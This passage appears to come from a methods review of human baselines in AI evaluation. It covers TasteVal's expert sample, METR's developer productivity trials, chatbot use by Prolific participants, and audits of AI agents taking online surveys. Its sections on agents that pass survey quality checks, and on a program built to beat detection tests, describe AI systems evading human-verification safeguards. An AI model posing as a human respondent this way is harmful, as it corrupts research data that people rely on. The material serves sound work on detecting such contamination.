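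An average does not rise systematically as more people take part, so it is better suited to a claim about the typical expert. But a useful comparison with the average requires more people than most expert studies can recruit. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model beats the average expert by half a standard deviation, a study needs about 32 experts, even if the model's score and the spread of human scores are known exactly. Showing a lead of one standard deviation takes about eight experts, and with three, the lead would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations.

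### Which researchers the 24 represent

The 24 experts in TasteVal come from a narrow population of accomplished AI researchers who could spare about 67 hours for paid outside work. Full-time staff at a leading AI company would often lack the time or their employer's permission. Jaffe and Sherburn do not report how they found the experts or how many others declined, so readers cannot tell how selective the recruitment was.

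TasteVal's experts also worked without AI help, although many AI researchers now use it to plan and interpret experiments. The baseline therefore comes only from people who accepted this restriction, which some software developers invited to METR's trials refused.

The experts were also new to the set-up. A monitoring system rejected experiments whose descriptions were too vague or too detailed. It rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per attempt in the human baseline, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all human attempts, the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, which suggests that people were still learning how to write acceptable descriptions. Jaffe and Sherburn do not consider the rejections clear evidence that the experts underperformed. Rejections used no computing time, although they did take up the experts' own time.

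If the researchers are capable, comparing a model with them is enough to show that it can outperform several capable researchers on these tasks. The comparison cannot be used to estimate what share of AI researchers the model outperforms, because 24 people from prominent organisations do not represent the profession.

The trend over time depends less on who was recruited. TasteVal's efficiency measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If every expert had been twice as efficient, all the models would have scored about half as high, but the doubling time would have stayed much the same. However, Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a different baseline could affect the trend as well as the individual scores.

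### What reports say about their human baselines

TasteVal describes its experts in more detail than many evaluations do. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to show reliably how human and AI performance differ, so they question claims of "super-human" performance.

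Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, so at most 21 gave both. Kang and colleagues note that some of the baselines may have been carefully done, but readers cannot check.

Their own experiment shows that the testing conditions matter as well as the participants. They gave the same questions to 100 people on Prolific under four conditions. Participants who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question scored 67%. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81%. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

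*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, proposes a standard for AI companies' reports on whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. A report with a human baseline should describe the sample and how the evaluators recruited it, give statistics on human performance, explain how the human test differed from the AI test, and say how they got people to perform at their best. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the full standard and found noticeable gaps.

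McCaslin and colleagues say that many of their criteria also apply outside chemistry and biology. By these criteria, TasteVal does well on how it prepared and paid its experts and on the conditions they shared with the models. Its main omission is how Jaffe and Sherburn recruited the experts. By contrast, surveys of programmers on Prolific often describe recruitment and screening step by step but leave it unclear how many participants can program.

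## Experts who decline to take part: METR's trials with software developers

Anyone can read open-source developers' code, so they do not have to prove that they can program, as programmers on Prolific do. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used these public records to recruit developers for two trials of whether AI makes them faster. Recruiting developers directly removed the doubt about their expertise but did not prevent self-selection. By the second trial, a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part.

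### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues looked for regular contributors to large, popular projects. They asked their professional networks, posted on Reddit and searched profiles on GitHub, which hosts open-source code. Of the 51 people who expressed interest, they kept about 20 who had a solid record on their project and were free to take part. Several dropped out early. METR also excluded three developers, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating. The final 16 had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

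Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They reported their own times and usually recorded their screens.

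They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression on the logarithm of time:

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(predicted time without AI) + random variation

change in time with AI = e^b − 1

Tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average than tasks done without it, but by chance they also had somewhat longer predicted times, a proxy for difficulty. After adjustment for predicted time, they took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%).

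The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. One of them, Philipp Burckhardt, later wrote in a blog post that AI might have helped less than expected or even got in the way (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*).

### What 16 people can tell about other developers

The interval of 2% to 39% mainly reflects variation between tasks. To apply the result to other developers, a researcher also has to allow for differences between people, just as a rating study has to allow for differences between raters:

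variance of the average effect = variance between developers / 16 + variance between tasks / 246

The variance between developers measures how much AI's true effect differs from person to person, while the variance between tasks measures how far each developer's results on individual tasks scatter around that developer's own effect.

Suppose that AI's effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 16 developers, this variation alone gives a standard error of 5 points (20 divided by the square root of 16), however many tasks each developer completes. If the published interval covers only the variation between tasks, adding the variation between developers widens it to roughly −1% to +43%, so it no longer excludes zero.

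The developers also contributed unequal numbers of tasks, from two to 28 each. The part of the estimate's variance that comes from differences between developers is therefore about what it would be with 14 developers who each contributed the same number of tasks.

Becker and colleagues did not choose their 16 developers at random, so they did not treat them as a random sample of a wider group when calculating their main interval. When they instead resampled the developers and then each developer's tasks, the interval was somewhat wider. They estimate that AI slowed 75% of the developers, so the effect probably varied from person to person.

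One of METR's side results, the estimated benefit of AI for developers experienced with Cursor, depended heavily on one person. At first, only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and this developer was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the study. This developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduced the estimated benefit to about zero.

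### The late-2025 trial

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools and a wider range of projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the data were unreliable.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
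| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%); new: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero. The gap between returning and new developers is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The change from +19% to −18% is roughly a little over two standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the ten developers who returned chose to do so, and they may differ from the other six.

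Having more developers and tasks did not help with the problems that worried METR. Most of these problems arose because developers chose whether to join, which tasks to submit and which to finish.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

During 2025, more open-source developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out programming tasks with little supervision. METR found it harder to recruit and keep participants because more developers did not want to give up AI for half their tasks. One developer from the early-2025 trial felt torn between helping with the research and using AI.

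If the developers who decline to take part are those who gain most from AI, the trial underestimates the average gain across all developers, even though random assignment keeps the comparison fair for those who join.

METR knows only that the developers who declined to take part have high expectations of AI. Such expectations can be badly wrong, as the early-2025 participants expected AI to save them time but took longer with it. Their predictions still helped to identify where AI was more useful. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they predicted the largest savings (a third or more), and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. This gives some support to METR's view that the most optimistic developers gain more from AI, though not necessarily as much as they expect.

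Becker and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that heavy AI users might decline to take part. The issue had not come up during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another round because they did not want to work without AI on half their tasks. This participant had earned $150 an hour, so low pay cannot be the only reason for refusals.

### Tasks that developers hold back

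Developers who joined the trial could still withhold individual tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI halves the time needed for four of them and saves no time on the other six, so the true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial's estimate falls to 12.5%, the average across the remaining eight tasks (2 × 50% / 8).

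The last column of the table changes one assumption: AI makes the other six tasks take 20% longer.

| Share of helpful tasks withheld | Average saving if AI has no effect on other tasks | Average saving if AI slows other tasks by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true average) | 20% | 8% |
| A quarter | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Half | 12.5% | −2.5% |
| All | 0% | −20% |

A trial can therefore find that AI slows developers down when it actually saves them time overall.

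METR's survey does not show how large this bias was. It found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld at least one task, but this figure counts someone who withheld one task out of 30 the same as someone who withheld 20. METR believes that the missing tasks are a minority, which would limit the bias.

### Tasks left unfinished

After submitting tasks, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Unlike withholding tasks, this happens after random assignment and can make the finished tasks differ between the two conditions.

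Suppose that half of all tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, and that AI halves both times. The true averages are 6 hours without AI and 3 with it. If developers abandon half of the 10-hour tasks when they cannot use AI, the average for the finished tasks without AI falls to about 4.7 hours. AI then appears to cut the average time by 36% instead of 50%. If developers mostly abandoned quick tasks, AI would appear to save more time than it does, but that seems less likely.

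METR adjusts for how long developers predict each task will take. This can correct for tasks they expected to be long, but not for tasks that turned out harder than expected, because developers make their predictions before starting work.

Unfinished tasks were less of a concern in the early-2025 trial. Developers failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it, and AI still slowed those who finished every task by 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the work was too hard. When asked, they said that whether they could use AI had not affected these decisions, and the researchers reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks.

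### Lower pay

METR cut the hourly rate from $150 to $50, which probably made developers more likely to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks. If a task takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, doing it without AI adds 18 hours, for which METR would pay $900 at the lower rate and $2,700 at the higher one. A developer who values an hour at $100 would value those 18 hours at $1,800, and so would lose $900 at the lower rate and gain $900 at the higher one. The lower rate therefore mainly deters people who expect AI to save them a lot of time, which lowers the estimated benefit of AI.

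Lower pay may also deter developers who have better-paid work. Nobody knows whether AI helps these developers more or less than it helps others, so the direction of this bias is unclear.

Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks higher expectations of AI explain most of the increase in selection. But pay and expectations changed between the same two trials, so their effects are hard to separate. METR could test the effect of pay by offering randomly chosen developers different rates and comparing who accepts.

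### Why METR called the data unreliable

Refusals and withheld tasks both probably make AI look less useful than it is, so METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are likely lower bounds on the true benefit. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Random error can make a lower bound of this kind too high, even if selection lowers the trial's result on average. The interval for returning developers runs from a 38% reduction in time to a 9% increase, so the true saving could be well below 18% even among the developers and tasks in the trial.

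METR also had trouble measuring time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was, while leaving out time spent checking on the agent would make it look faster. Some developers also produced work of different quality in the two conditions, for example with more tests or documentation in one, so equal times did not always mean equal output.

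The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to estimate how much the time saved with AI varied. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose one that gave a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller. In a separate model that estimated an effect for each developer, the largest reduction was 25%.

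TFD then makes a rough adjustment for selection. It assumes that half of all tasks and half of all developers are missing, that the missing tasks benefit by a further 7 points, and that the missing developers gain as much as the biggest gainer in the sample. Under these assumptions, the average saving is about 20%. The assumptions deliberately favour a large benefit, and TFD does not offer 20% as a best guess. The true saving could still be higher, because the developers who stayed away might gain more than anyone who took part.

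### Redesigns that keep a group without AI

METR proposed six ways forward, three of which still compare people with and without AI. One of these three is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly for higher pay. More developers may accept a few days without AI than several weeks, and closer supervision could make them finish what they start. But at $150 an hour, the same budget buys only a third as many hours as at $50. A short experiment also leaves out long projects, where the benefit of AI may differ.

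METR could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more reason to refuse to take part, because they risk losing AI for the whole study. This design also has less statistical power, because differences in developers' general speed no longer cancel out. If 56 developers are split evenly into two groups, and their average speeds have a standard deviation of 40%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points however many tasks they do.

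People who know they are in the group without AI may also behave differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that they may become discouraged and try less hard, which exaggerates AI's benefit, or work harder to prove a point, which hides it. They may also use AI anyway. Becker and colleagues checked 54 recordings of no-AI tasks from the early-2025 trial and found AI use in three.

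The remaining option is to give everyone the same task. Developers cannot withhold it, and researchers can compare the results more directly, but the trial is less realistic. The early-2025 participants worked on code they had known for years, and this familiarity seems to be one reason AI slowed them down. Their expertise in that code would not help them with a task that is new to everyone.

METR has since piloted a fixed task in which nobody has to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

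An expert who would never work without AI might well agree to this comparison between two AI models, although some may object to using the older one. But the comparison measures only how much better one model is than the other, not how much either improves on working without AI. Because the pilot used only one task, it also cannot show how the benefit varies across research work.

### Measuring without a group that gives up AI

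METR's other three proposals are to observe developers' ordinary work, ask developers about that work, and test AI systems without developers. None of these needs a no-AI group, so experts would not have to stop using AI, but each brings back a problem that the trials were meant to solve.

Observational data on developers' use of AI are plentiful. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could provide an upper limit on productivity gains. Companies also produce such data when they introduce new tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines one such rollout at Microsoft. But developers tend to use AI on tasks that suit it, so comparing those tasks with the rest would mix the effect of AI with the developers' reasons for using it.

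Output can also be misleading. After Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implied more than a twofold gain for individual researchers. Converting the increase in code into that gain requires economic assumptions about how people shift their work towards tasks that AI has made easier.

Questionnaires reach more people and cost much less. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked the harder question of how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

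Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavy users were also more likely to answer, selection would inflate the survey's results, whereas selection probably lowered the results of the late-2025 trial. The true figure could still lie outside the range between the two results, because respondents can also misjudge their own gains. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

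The survey also gives some idea of how much developers would mind working without AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and a few named more than their whole estimated salary. METR considers these answers weak evidence and suggests that a future survey could actually take AI away from some respondents for a month, but developers would refuse to take part for the same reasons they refused the trials.

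Testing AI systems on their own avoids having to persuade people to work without AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, but that these skills are becoming harder to measure. However, success on such tests does not translate directly into time saved, because they leave out the time a developer spends describing a task and checking the result. METR also reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automated tests in one popular benchmark.

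METR has also tried to measure AI's effect inside a company. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing resources, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

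This approach can include heavy users who would refuse a trial, but METR had to judge what would have happened without AI instead of observing it. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

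## Participants who answer with AI help: chat histories and fake respondents

Some of METR's developers said they did not want to work without AI. Participants in an online study can use AI without telling the researchers, by asking a chatbot in another window and pasting or selecting its answer.

When participants answer with AI help, their answers may not show what they think. In AI evaluation, a rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better also relies on the judgement of the kind of system being tested. Researchers often check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Suppose the two agree on 70% of items when people decide for themselves. If careless raters copied the AI judge on a tenth of the items, measured agreement would rise to 73%, making the AI judge look better.

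Veselovsky and colleagues similarly argued in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that crowdworkers' answers, which researchers use as a human "gold standard" for checking AI output, lose that value if the workers used AI to write them. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that depend on human opinion or expertise, such as choosing the better of two replies or marking a comment as toxic.

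### Chat histories from 408 people

Earlier estimates of how often participants use AI relied on self-reports or error-prone detection software. Sehgal and colleagues also asked participants about their AI use, but then looked at what they had typed into ChatGPT.

In a survey of 2,500 Prolific participants, 504 answered a direct question about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% of them said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. Participants saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true. Only some of the lists included the statement about using AI, so if the average count was 0.14 higher on those lists, about 14% of people had used it. The resulting estimate was 14.2% (95% interval 9.7% to 18.7%), not significantly different from the direct answers.

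For the second part, 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly shared both their chat histories and their Prolific records, which give the start and end times of each study. In 12,564 of 712,930 submissions (1.76%), the person had sent ChatGPT a message during the study. Some of these messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, classify the messages. A submission counted as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied or substantially added to an answer, whether or not the study allowed it. The model and the paper's lead author agreed on 88 of the 100 submissions they both classified.

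By this definition, 7,100 submissions were assisted, or 1.00% (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The rate did not detectably increase between December 2022 and February 2026, although chatbots improved greatly in that time. Forty per cent of the assisted submissions had only one message and reply. In the rest, the messages typically spanned less than a third of the study, so most people seem to have asked about particular questions.

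About 68% of the 408 people had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but only 13.5% had used it for at least 2% of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of all assisted submissions. They averaged roughly 217 assisted submissions, compared with about ten for the other people who had used it. Even these 21 used it for only about one in 18 of their submissions.

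Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. In studies whose instructions clearly banned AI, they approved all 60 of the assisted submissions they made a decision on. Requiring participants to have a high approval rate, as many studies do, therefore does little to keep out people who use AI.

A study that asks only for clicks is also at risk. Rating two chatbots' replies, for example, requires a subjective judgment in a fixed format. About 53% of AI-assisted submissions included help with choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% included help with something personal or subjective, such as a preference or an evaluation.

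### Who donated a history

These 408 people had selected themselves at several stages. They came from an earlier study of ChatGPT use, which was open to people who used ChatGPT every week and had had an account for at least a month. Of the 2,884 people who qualified, 767 completed the study and donated their chat history. When the researchers later asked them for their Prolific records, 425 agreed, and 408 of those had usable data. The final group is 14% of those who qualified.

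The second request probably did little to distort the result. The invitation did not mention the chat histories, although the consent form said the researchers might link the answers to earlier records. Those who agreed and those who did not both had a median of about one ChatGPT conversation every four days.

The first request is more worrying, because it asked Prolific members for the chats that would show whether they had used ChatGPT on Prolific. Someone who used it there every day had a reason to refuse, or to delete some conversations first. Either would make the 1% too low.

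Suppose the 86% who qualified but did not donate used ChatGPT on 3% of their submissions, three times the donors' rate. The rate among everyone who qualified would then be about 2.7%. Prolific also has members who rarely or never use ChatGPT. If only weekly users, about 63% of participants, ever got help from it, and everyone did the same number of studies, the rate across the platform would be about 1.7%. For the platform-wide rate to reach 10%, those who qualified but did not donate would need to have used ChatGPT on their submissions about 18 times as often as donors did.

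The true figures could be higher, because about three quarters of the 408 people used another AI service more than once a month and the researchers did not see those conversations. The rate may also be higher among completed studies, since submissions that ended early gave people less opportunity to use AI. Sehgal and colleagues leave open whether 1% overestimates or underestimates the rate across Prolific as a whole.

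The survey is another reason for caution. If 63% of participants use ChatGPT weekly, and 68% of those have used it on a study, at least 43% of participants should have done so, but only 11% to 14% reported it. This may be because the donors had taken part in more studies. People may also forget a single question they once asked a chatbot, and hiding individual answers in a list does not help them remember.

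### Why single studies find more

Most studies of individual tasks have found much higher rates than 1%.

| Study | Setting | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023 | Summarising texts on Mechanical Turk | An estimated 33% to 46% of workers used AI |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025 | A crowdsourced task with a request not to use AI | Up to 24% used it anyway |
| Asher and colleagues, 2026 | Three Prolific studies with written answers | About 9% of participants probably had AI or other outside help |
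| Rilla and colleagues, 2026 | An open question in a pilot on Prolific | 45% copied or pasted something |
| Sehgal and colleagues, 2026 | More than 127,000 studies on Prolific | 1% of submissions by weekly ChatGPT users |

Veselovsky and colleagues trained software to distinguish summaries written by people from those written by AI, applied it to workers' submissions and checked the results against keystroke records. Asher, Gold and colleagues, in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), looked for participants who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The 45% comes from *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026). This figure is the weakest evidence of AI use, because people also copy and paste for other reasons, but many of the answers did look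 machine-written. One included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

The results differ largely because the studies counted different things. Summarising a long text is tedious and a chatbot does it in seconds, so few tasks are more tempting to hand over to one. The 1% is an average over all studies on Prolific, most of which are probably less tempting. Asher and colleagues also counted participants in a few studies, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions over three years.

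Researchers should therefore expect a rate of AI help well above 1% when an AI evaluation asks participants to write prompts, summarise documents or answer hard questions. In the donated records, the odds of AI help were higher in longer and better-paid studies, which is a problem for researchers who raise pay to attract skilled people.

### Programs that take surveys by themselves

A person who asks a chatbot for help is still taking the study, but an AI agent, which can operate a web browser, could take it with nobody present. In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that such an agent could complete surveys and pass the usual quality checks. In the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood calls this a "potentially existential threat" to online surveys.

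Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extended the warning to psychology experiments. Based on patterns in response times, they suggested that such programs might already have taken part in one of their own studies on Prolific. Chetverikov then showed that these patterns were not enough to establish this. In a follow-up, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted the criticism but kept their main warning, because they had built programs that could complete three typical experiments.

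In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over many studies. They argue that Westwood's warning does not distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot, programs that someone sends to a single survey, and programs that maintain their own accounts. They also complain that Westwood withheld the program's code, so others could not test the claims. *PNAS* rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

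The two sides disagree about whether programs often complete surveys, though both accept that they can. Two audits from 2026 provide evidence on how common it is.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% from each of the other platforms. Even the detected responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned automated scripts than of modern AI. Differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents affected the data much more than AI agents did.

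Prolific paid for this audit and supplied the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood told the site that nobody could verify the results without access to the tool. In a test, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people, but the test was small enough that the tool could still miss about 2% of AI agents or wrongly flag about 2% of people.

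University researchers ran the other audit, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). To measure how often real people fail their tests, they tested 211 people in a room with a research assistant, and 2.4% failed. The failure rate was 6.0% among 200 respondents on Prolific, 19.6% on the survey firm Qualtrics's panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 7.5 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. People who paste answers can also fail these tests, so a failure doesn't always mean that a program answered.

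The independent audit mostly supports Rothschild and colleagues on Prolific. Its results for other platforms are less reassuring, and neither audit can count programs that passed every test. The university team thinks such programs are unlikely to matter much at present. Two commercial agents sometimes passed when a person helped them, but the only program that passed every time had a designer who knew the tests in advance. That program cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1.

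### When assisted answers shrink an effect and when they inflate it

The damage from a given share of assisted answers depends on what those answers look like. In an experiment that compares two groups,

observed effect = (1 − p) × true effect + p × effect among assisted answers

where p is the share of assisted answers, assumed to be the same in both groups. If a chatbot gives the same answer whatever the participant was shown, the effect among assisted answers is zero. A true effect of 0.40 standard deviations then becomes 0.36 when 10% of answers are assisted, and 0.396 when 1% are. To have the same chance of detecting the smaller effect, a study needs about 23% more participants in the first case and 2% more in the second. Asher and colleagues' simulations, which used the rates of undetected help in their own studies, gave an increase of up to 30%.

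AI help inflates the measured effect when assisted answers show a larger effect than people's own. This could happen if the chatbot infers from the materials what the researchers expect to find. If the effect among assisted answers is 1.0, a true effect of 0.40 is measured as 0.46 when 10% of answers are assisted. Rilla and colleagues add that AI answers tend to vary less than people's, which also inflates an effect measured in standard deviations.

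Flagged responses can also distort averages. In the university audit, respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk average was 2.33, but without the flagged responses it fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the average among people tested in person. A study of attitudes to AI that used the raw Mechanical Turk data would have greatly overstated the human participants' tolerance.

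AI help is likely to make human baselines too high. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If they were 9% of a sample, they would raise its average by up to 0.14 standard deviations. On the graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier, Prolific participants answered 38% correctly and GPT-5-mini 68%. If 38% is what people score alone, and a tenth of the answers had come from GPT-5-mini, the baseline would have been 41% and the model's lead 27 points instead of 30. If participants had used a stronger chatbot, the lead would have been smaller still, and the study would have been partly comparing one AI system with another.

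When a survey estimates a share, such as the percentage of people who prefer model A, the error from AI-assisted answers cannot exceed p, their share of the sample. At the 1% rate from the donated histories, that is at most one percentage point. The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed by nine points on whether to ban sentient AI, so for opinion surveys on Prolific, who joins the panel currently looks like a larger problem than AI help.

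The effect of AI use is less predictable in small rating studies. If each rater has a 1% chance of using AI, a study with three raters has a 3% chance of including at least one who does, and that person could affect a third of the ratings. A study with 100 raters will probably include at least one, but each rater supplies only 1% of the ratings.

### What Prolific checks and refunds

Prolific offers researchers two kinds of check. The first looks for people who paste chatbot text into their answers to open questions, and was released in May 2025, according to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*. The second looks for AI agents by how they behave throughout the study, and works with any type of question.

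Prolific's refund promise applies only to the second check. *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers researchers credits for future studies worth double the cost of any submission that the check rates as "low authenticity". The researcher must have switched the check on and built the study with one of four supported tools. The offer covers studies published since 31 March 2026 and excludes researchers in Italy, Spain and Brazil.

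The promise gives Prolific a reason to keep out only the agents that its own check would catch, because Prolific pays nothing for an agent that the check misses, even if the researcher has other evidence. The promise also does not cover people who copy from a chatbot, as participants did in the donated histories. The first check examines only open questions, so neither it nor the promise covers a rater who asks ChatGPT which reply is better and then clicks on that reply.

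*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) points out that nobody has independently tested platforms' defences against people who are trying to get around them.

### Pew's test of three ways to remove bogus respondents

Researchers can also screen participants themselves, but this can make a sample worse. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three screening methods for the Pew Research Center on 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace. Bogus respondents make no effort to answer truthfully and want only the reward. They don't necessarily use AI, and only about 1% of the written answers in this November 2024 survey looked machine-written.

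One method was a set of trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether the respondent had been to the International Space Station. Ten per cent said they had. Another was Sentry, an automated system from CloudResearch that questions people before a survey and checks their device and location. The last was to ask for a name and address and keep only people listed in a commercial file of registered voters.

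Nobody knew which respondents were bogus, so Mercer compared signs of careless answering before and after each method.

| | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave an irrelevant or nonsensical written answer | Average effect of answer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | – | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Sentry | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
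| Voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 9 points |

The last column shows how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first. The order of the answers should make no difference to a careful reader. Trap questions did about as well as Sentry while removing far fewer people.

Matching to the voter file made two of the three measures worse, mainly because it removed people who refused to give a name and address. About half the sample refused, and they made up nearly four fifths of those removed. Most seem to have been genuine respondents who valued their privacy. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. The method also kept some bogus respondents because the details they gave matched a real voter, though perhaps not themselves.

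Removing bogus respondents also made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote less accurate. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied in the sample, although Trump had won the election by about two points. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, six with Sentry and seven with the voter file. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and bogus ones had hidden this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Mercer thinks bogus respondents say they voted for whoever won, because similar respondents in an earlier study claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020.

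An accurate result can therefore come from two errors that happen to cancel. Better screening removes one of them, so the other, self-selection among the genuine participants, is no longer offset.

### Exclusion as a form of selection

Excluding a participant changes the sample, just as a refusal to take part would. The result stays unbiased only if the remaining genuine participants answer like the genuine ones who were excluded.

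When few participants use AI, many of those removed by a check will be genuine. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 participants used AI, and that a check catches all ten but also flags 2.4% of the rest, the same percentage that failed the university team's tests in person. The check will flag about 24 genuine participants, who will make up about 70% of those removed. The same arithmetic applies to impostors among self-declared programmers.

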